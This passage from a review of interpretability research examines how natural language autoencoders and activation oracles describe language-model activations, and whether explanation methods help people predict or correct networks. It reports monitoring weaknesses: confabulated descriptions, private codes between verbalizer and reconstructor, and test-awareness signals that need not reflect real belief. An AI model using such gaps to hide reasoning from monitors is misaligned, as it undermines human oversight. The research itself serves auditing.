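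Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect the answers. But the difference between the two reconstructions contains the content of the edit, so they think the model may react as if someone had added "even numbers are penalized" to the prompt. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that the original activation was the belief about rewards that the description suggested.

The NLA's measure of test awareness also changed as expected. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. Signs of test awareness became less common or did not change in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. In six tests, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell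 accordingly each time. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that responds only to artificial wording or exam formatting would change in the same way.

### Themes, names and details

The clearest evidence of confabulation is in claims about the text the model has read, because anyone can check them against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA. Claims about themes were true 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention.

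They found that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were neither stated nor implied by the input text. A correct claim about something the model had inferred, such as a user's nationality, could fail this test, so the figures may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. But many of the errors are inventions. For example,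 one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The same descriptions were still informative. A judge given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. As the reconstructions improved, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Neither result suggests that training an NLA to reconstruct better makes its claims truer.

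### A good reconstruction from false claims

Suppose an NLA for the X-ray classifier writes "a printed letter" whenever the activation encodes a shadow on the lung, and "a shadow on the lung" whenever it encodes a printed letter. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it recovers every activation as well as it would from correct descriptions, but a doctor who read the descriptions would be wrong every time about what the activation encodes.

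Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes the relabelling. Even a high reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the descriptions are true when taken at face value.

The warm start and the penalty for drifting from the warm start's writing style make a complete swap unlikely in a real NLA. Individual false claims can survive more easily. Some don't hurt the reconstruction because the reconstructor doesn't use them, and others improve it. For example, an invented Korean source still indicates that the text is about Korean history. This fits another result from the deletion experiment, where false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones.

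### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. The test changes one claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the description alone and runs the reconstructor again:

grounding of a claim = score of the original description − score with that claim changed

The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A claim counts as grounded if the score falls by more than a chosen threshold.

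Dingeto applied this to 1,517 claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, but hiding its content words made the score collapse. The reconstructor seems to depend on the gist of the whole description, which changing a single detail barely alters.

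The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses content that the activation does encode. In a control using a topic Dingeto knew was encoded, a related test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be around 8%, but this is a rough estimate because the control worked differently. An ungrounded claim can also be true if the reconstructor ignores it.

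Many of the details may be missing from the activation itself. Simple probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. If a name is no longer in the activation, even a perfect verbalizer can only leave it out or guess.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, built from templates so that every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. The verbalizer might write "mirror" to signal something unrelated to mirrors, and the reconstructor would learn what it signalled. One code used a fact that the target model hadn't read yet, so the verbalizer's wording couldn't have described the activation.

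To detect the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. For the facts that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. This is a stronger test than paraphrasing alone because it directly checks whether a reconstructor without that training can use the text.

It is unclear how common such codes are in larger NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs. Denamganaï found some in the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B but none in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

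### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false statements written by Claude instead of Claude's usual summaries. They then trained the NLA in the usual way and had a judge check its claims against the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims afterwards |
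|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were implausible. Training made the second NLA's claims only slightly more plausible, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims considerably less plausible.

A few true statements may explain the good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word strongly affects the activation at that point. The final paragraph of each ordinary summary deals with the last word, and in a side experiment, an NLA that started from only that paragraph reached 0.67. False claims could also help reconstruction if they vary systematically with the subject of the text.

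Training did remove some false content. In another version, every description in the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same in every description, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. False claims that differ between activations could still help it do so.

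The results may be worse than those for a larger model. Even the ordinary Qwen NLA made far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 NLA, although it reconstructed activations better (the Opus 4.6 NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance). Comparing scores across models is risky, but these two don't suggest that NLAs that explain more variance make more true claims.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

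Errors about the text are relatively harmless because the reader can check the text. Šekrst and Geld's objection concerns claims about what the model is doing, such as softening bad news. They distinguish words that identify an activation from words that characterize what it does. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second indicates why Texas matters in the question about Dallas. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, training would not favour the second.

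The deletion experiment doesn't answer this objection, since it covered only claims about the text. The rhyme and reward experiments come closer to answering it, because the edited words changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence came from running the model, and that a false description could have had an equally good reconstruction score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works for ordinary behaviour but is hard to follow where people most want to use NLAs. Nobody can directly observe whether a deployed model believes it is being tested or has a hidden aim. This is a serious problem, but it applies to any method for reading such states, including probes.

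Denamganaï tested a related distinction using conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, about 95 for each model. Each conversation had a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. A judge ranked these accounts after reading either the NLA's description or the conversation. The results are on a scale where 0% means the evidence was no more useful than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

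The judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's description, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation. With an activation oracle's answer, it scored 19%, little better than the NLA's 12%. The NLA's descriptions were much better for finding which conversation an account belonged to, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen across the methods Denamganaï tried. They therefore help a reader recognise a conversation but are a poor guide to exactly what happened in it.

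In another test, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with hints, and Denamganaï checked whether the NLA's descriptions revealed that the model had chosen an answer because of the hint. The conversation alone doesn't show this, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to find out. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

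### More than the input text?

A true description may still reveal nothing about the network if the describing model has recovered the input text and answered from that. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared methods that give a language model the activations against giving the same model only the text and the question.

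| What the answering model received | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, with no special training | 0.38 | 0.27 |

On average, access to the activations did not improve accuracy. Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This also gave an average accuracy of 0.64. A method can therefore do well on such questions without using anything the target model has learned.

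They also gave the two models different knowledge. When the describing model had knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to give its own answer, so an auditor could wrongly attribute that knowledge to the target. This problem is hard to notice when the describing model starts as a copy of the target, as in most oracles and NLAs, because the two usually have the same knowledge.

These results mainly show that the questions were unsuitable for testing such methods. The secret-word tests are better because the text never contains the word. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found another case in which descriptions helped. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. The model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than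 when it read the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

The descriptions seem to have brought out information that Qwen3-8B represents but doesn't report well. They did not reveal anything missing from the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate using the text alone. The descriptions may still help an auditor who has no stronger model to read the text.

### How sure is the oracle?

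Activation oracles rarely express uncertainty, so *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests five methods of scoring confidence in their answers. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The tests covered four oracles for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each oracle and method.

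The table gives the range across the four oracles for three of the methods. Separation is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
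| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence that the oracles stated was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one case where the secret word was "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

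The oracles were also more accurate when they chose from a list of candidate words. When they answered freely, most of their errors were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which often came from the question itself. The list excluded these words, and the oracles then found the right word in a third to a half of those cases. An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list, so checking whether an oracle's repeated answers agree is the better option, although an oracle can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

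Confidence scores may also miss anything missing from an oracle's descriptions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles can develop blind spots for concepts that were constantly present in their training.

### Training for truer descriptions

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that an NLA's reconstructor has to make a single guess. Imagine that an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

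2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. "Horizontal" leaves this at 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative word.

Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to determine which is correct, and the verbalizer gets credit for the word. The table shows the share of unsupported claims after training.

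| Target model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing defects. The improvement is substantial, but most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information but does not require the verbalizer's descriptions of it to be true.

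Bazzani and Mossing more directly rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, using a judge that compared the claims with the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used the judge only for a final 50 steps. This made the claims that the judge could check substantially more accurate, but the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. The judge also can't check claims about what the model is doing with the information, which Šekrst and Geld consider the most problematic.

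Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training doesn't always improve the descriptions. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer, although the reconstructions kept improving.

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences without grounding more of them. The method that worked, RECAP, trains the target model instead. It adds small linear predictors of chosen facts and trains the target model to keep those facts linearly predictable from an activation while it continues to learn to predict text.

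In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model with 160 million parameters, probes could read the chosen content reliably, but the NLA's claims about it were true only 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never without RECAP. RECAP also changes the network being explained, so it can't help with a finished model, and it covers only facts that people have chosen in advance. For those facts, a probe may be simpler and more reliable than an NLA.

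For an existing NLA, Šekrst and Geld suggest presenting the identifying and characterizing parts of a description separately, and reporting the error rate for claims that people can check. They also propose testing characterizing claims with the method from the rhyme experiment. An auditor would edit one claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. A failed prediction wouldn't always refute the claim, since the rabbit edit failed about half the time.

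## Do these explanations help people predict or correct a network?

An explanation may help people predict what a network will do, help them do the task better themselves, or make them trust the network more. It can have one of these effects without the others. Suppose a doctor learns that the X-ray classifier responds to a printed letter. The doctor can predict its answer for an X-ray with a letter and no shadow, but is no better at diagnosing lung disease and should trust the classifier less. If the explanation had mentioned only the shadow, the doctor would probably have trusted the classifier more and predicted the wrong answer for that X-ray.

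### Sorting gulls and cells

Qi and colleagues tested the XNN, the explanation net that reduces an activation to a few x-features, by having 30 people sort images into groups. The researchers scored each group by its purity, which is high if the network had assigned most of the group's images to the same class.

| What people saw | Gulls | Breast cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| XNN heatmaps | 72% | 79% |
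| A single heatmap | 62% | 69.6% |
| No explanation | 56% | 75% |

The XNN helped a lot with the gulls, which belonged to five similar-looking kinds. With the cells, its advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant, and people who saw a single heatmap did worse than people who saw none. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that after a brief learning period, people did almost as well as the networks on the cells, which left little for an explanation to improve. The team had expected the cells to be difficult for anyone without training in molecular biology.

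Scoring people on how well they predict the network's classes doesn't fully separate understanding the network from doing the task. If the network is usually right, someone who learns to recognise gulls will mostly agree with it without knowing how it works. The team later suggested asking people to predict the classes given by several networks of different quality. Someone who understands a poor network should be able to predict its mistakes.

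### Which covered photograph will score higher?

Shitole and colleagues asked people more directly about the network's behaviour. They showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two versions that had different parts covered. The students predicted which version the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds: an I-GOS heatmap, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a structured attention graph, the team's name for its graph of several sufficient regions.

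Students with the graph got an average of 8.6 answers right out of ten, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM; guessing would give 5. The graph raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while both heatmaps lowered it slightly. All three groups answered the same questions twice, so the second try alone can't explain the graph group's improvement.

The team suspects that a single heatmap misled students by drawing their attention to one region. For example, a doctor who saw only the shadow highlighted on the X-ray with both clues would wrongly expect the score to fall when the shadow is covered.

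Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With either heatmap, students were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The test suited the graph because it used photographs with more than one sufficient region, which are a minority, and asked about the effects of covering patches, which the graph displays. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. The students still had to reason about combinations they hadn't seen, but the result doesn't show that they could predict the network's behaviour on a new photograph.

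The graph also takes about 70% more time to use than a heatmap. Students took 140% more time with an earlier version than with no explanation and did no better, because they spent much of that time matching patches between the question and the graph. Highlighting the relevant parts cut the time by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. With 40 more students, Shitole and colleagues confirmed that removing either the highlighting or the graph structure lowered scores significantly. A faithful explanation can fail to help people if they can't find the part they need.

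### Predicting answers to new inputs

People understand a network better if they can predict its answers after the explanation is taken away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about networks that classified film reviews or used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer. In another test, they saw an input and the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

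LIME improved accuracy by 11 percentage points on the census data, from a baseline of about 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. On altered inputs, a method that compares the input with stored examples, called prototypes, improved accuracy by 9.5 points from about 63%. The 11-point and 9.5-point improvements were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. The uncertainty was also large, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20 points for LIME's improvement on the census data, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. The prototype method is itself a network designed to be explained, so we can infer little from its result about post-hoc explanations.

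An explanation can be correct and still not help people predict a network's answer. In one example, the network rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The Anchors method gave the rule that a sentence like this is very likely to be positive if it contains "bittersweet". When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the network's answer became negative. Even with explanations, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right. The Anchors rule can be true, but it doesn't cover sentences without "bittersweet".

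Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment on image classifiers, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied the classifier's answers to 15 images in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its answers to seven new images without any heatmaps. The usefulness of a heatmap method is

usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

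A value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. The table combines the three rounds.

| Heatmap shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People can easily apply this rule once they notice it. After the last round, those who had seen Grad-CAM's heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape, and some of the methods helped moderately. None of the methods helped with two similar species of fox.

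Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If the ears are highlighted in both species, a person still doesn't know whether the network uses their width, shape or something else. As support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The evidence comes from only three tasks, but it fits the complaint that the XNN's heatmaps left people guessing whether colour or shape mattered.

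They also compared usefulness with scores on the deletion test. Methods with better scores didn't tend to produce more useful heatmaps, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best. Engineers therefore can't rely on the deletion score to choose a method that will help people. This isn't strong evidence that faithfulness is unhelpful, since a mask can get a good deletion score by disrupting the network.

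### Noticing when the network is wrong

People who use a network's advice may benefit most from a warning that a particular answer is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined whether explanations help people spot wrong answers, in 19 studies with 950 people in total. In one task, participants saw a photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The task left out the class names so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

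| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Only Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method. The other three are networks designed to be easier to explain, and they did not solve the problem either.

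The explanations help people filter out wrong predictions only if the values in the two columns differ widely. Suppose one in five of a bird classifier's predictions is wrong, and people accept only those they believe after seeing Grad-CAM's heatmap. About 19% of the accepted predictions would still be wrong, so the checking would hardly reduce the error rate.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they succeeded 71% of the time when the network was right. When it was wrong and they needed to overrule it, they succeeded only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

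Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without explanations, because people in it would have had nothing to judge by. The study therefore can't show that explanations made people more gullible.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

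### What explanations add to the prediction

Many studies compare people who have an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who have neither. This can make explanations look useful even if all the benefit comes from the prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, also includes a comparison with people who had only the prediction. People with both did better than people working without AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people with only the prediction (7,706 participants).

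Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. On average, the type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential features, gave similar examples or described a change that would alter the answer. But an average can hide large differences between tasks, as with the huskies and the foxes.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a cleaner experiment, in which people see the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. It also recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors, as well as how confident they feel.

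Results with doctors look more encouraging at first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnostic performance. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar examples. In another, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heatmaps, though the heatmaps may have contributed little to that gain. Four studies found no significant change.

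*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that clinicians, too, often couldn't reliably tell right AI recommendations from wrong ones, and that their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but in some studies explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

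### More trust, same network

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Sixty of them measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. The review of explanation methods in medical imaging found that trust or confidence increased in 24 of 33 assessments.

This is evidence that explanations reassure people, but not that the explanations are faithful. A vague heatmap of the chest could raise a doctor's trust equally whether the classifier used the lungs or a printed letter. A faithful heatmap would lower the doctor's trust if the classifier used the letter.

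The Oregon State team saw this gap in many of its user studies, where simple heatmaps increased trust but didn't help people predict the network's output, and sometimes made their predictions worse. When Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, higher ratings didn't predict more accurate answers. For the census data, an explanation that combined several methods had an average rating of 5.1 but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

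Falling trust is also hard to interpret. In one of the medical imaging studies, clinicians trusted the AI less because the explanations highlighted the wrong places. That was the right reaction if the network used those places, but not if the heatmap method showed incorrectly what the network used.

Explanations seem most likely to help people correct a network when they reveal a mistake that people can recognise. Anyone can see that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, or that a printed letter isn't a sign of COVID-19. But a heatmap on a fox's ears shows a non-expert no such obvious mistake, even if it faithfully shows where the network went wrong.

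Written descriptions of activations could in principle supply the missing "what", but these studies of people mostly concern heatmaps, lists of features and examples. In the audit of the misbehaving Claude model, another language model, not a person, read the descriptions as the auditor.
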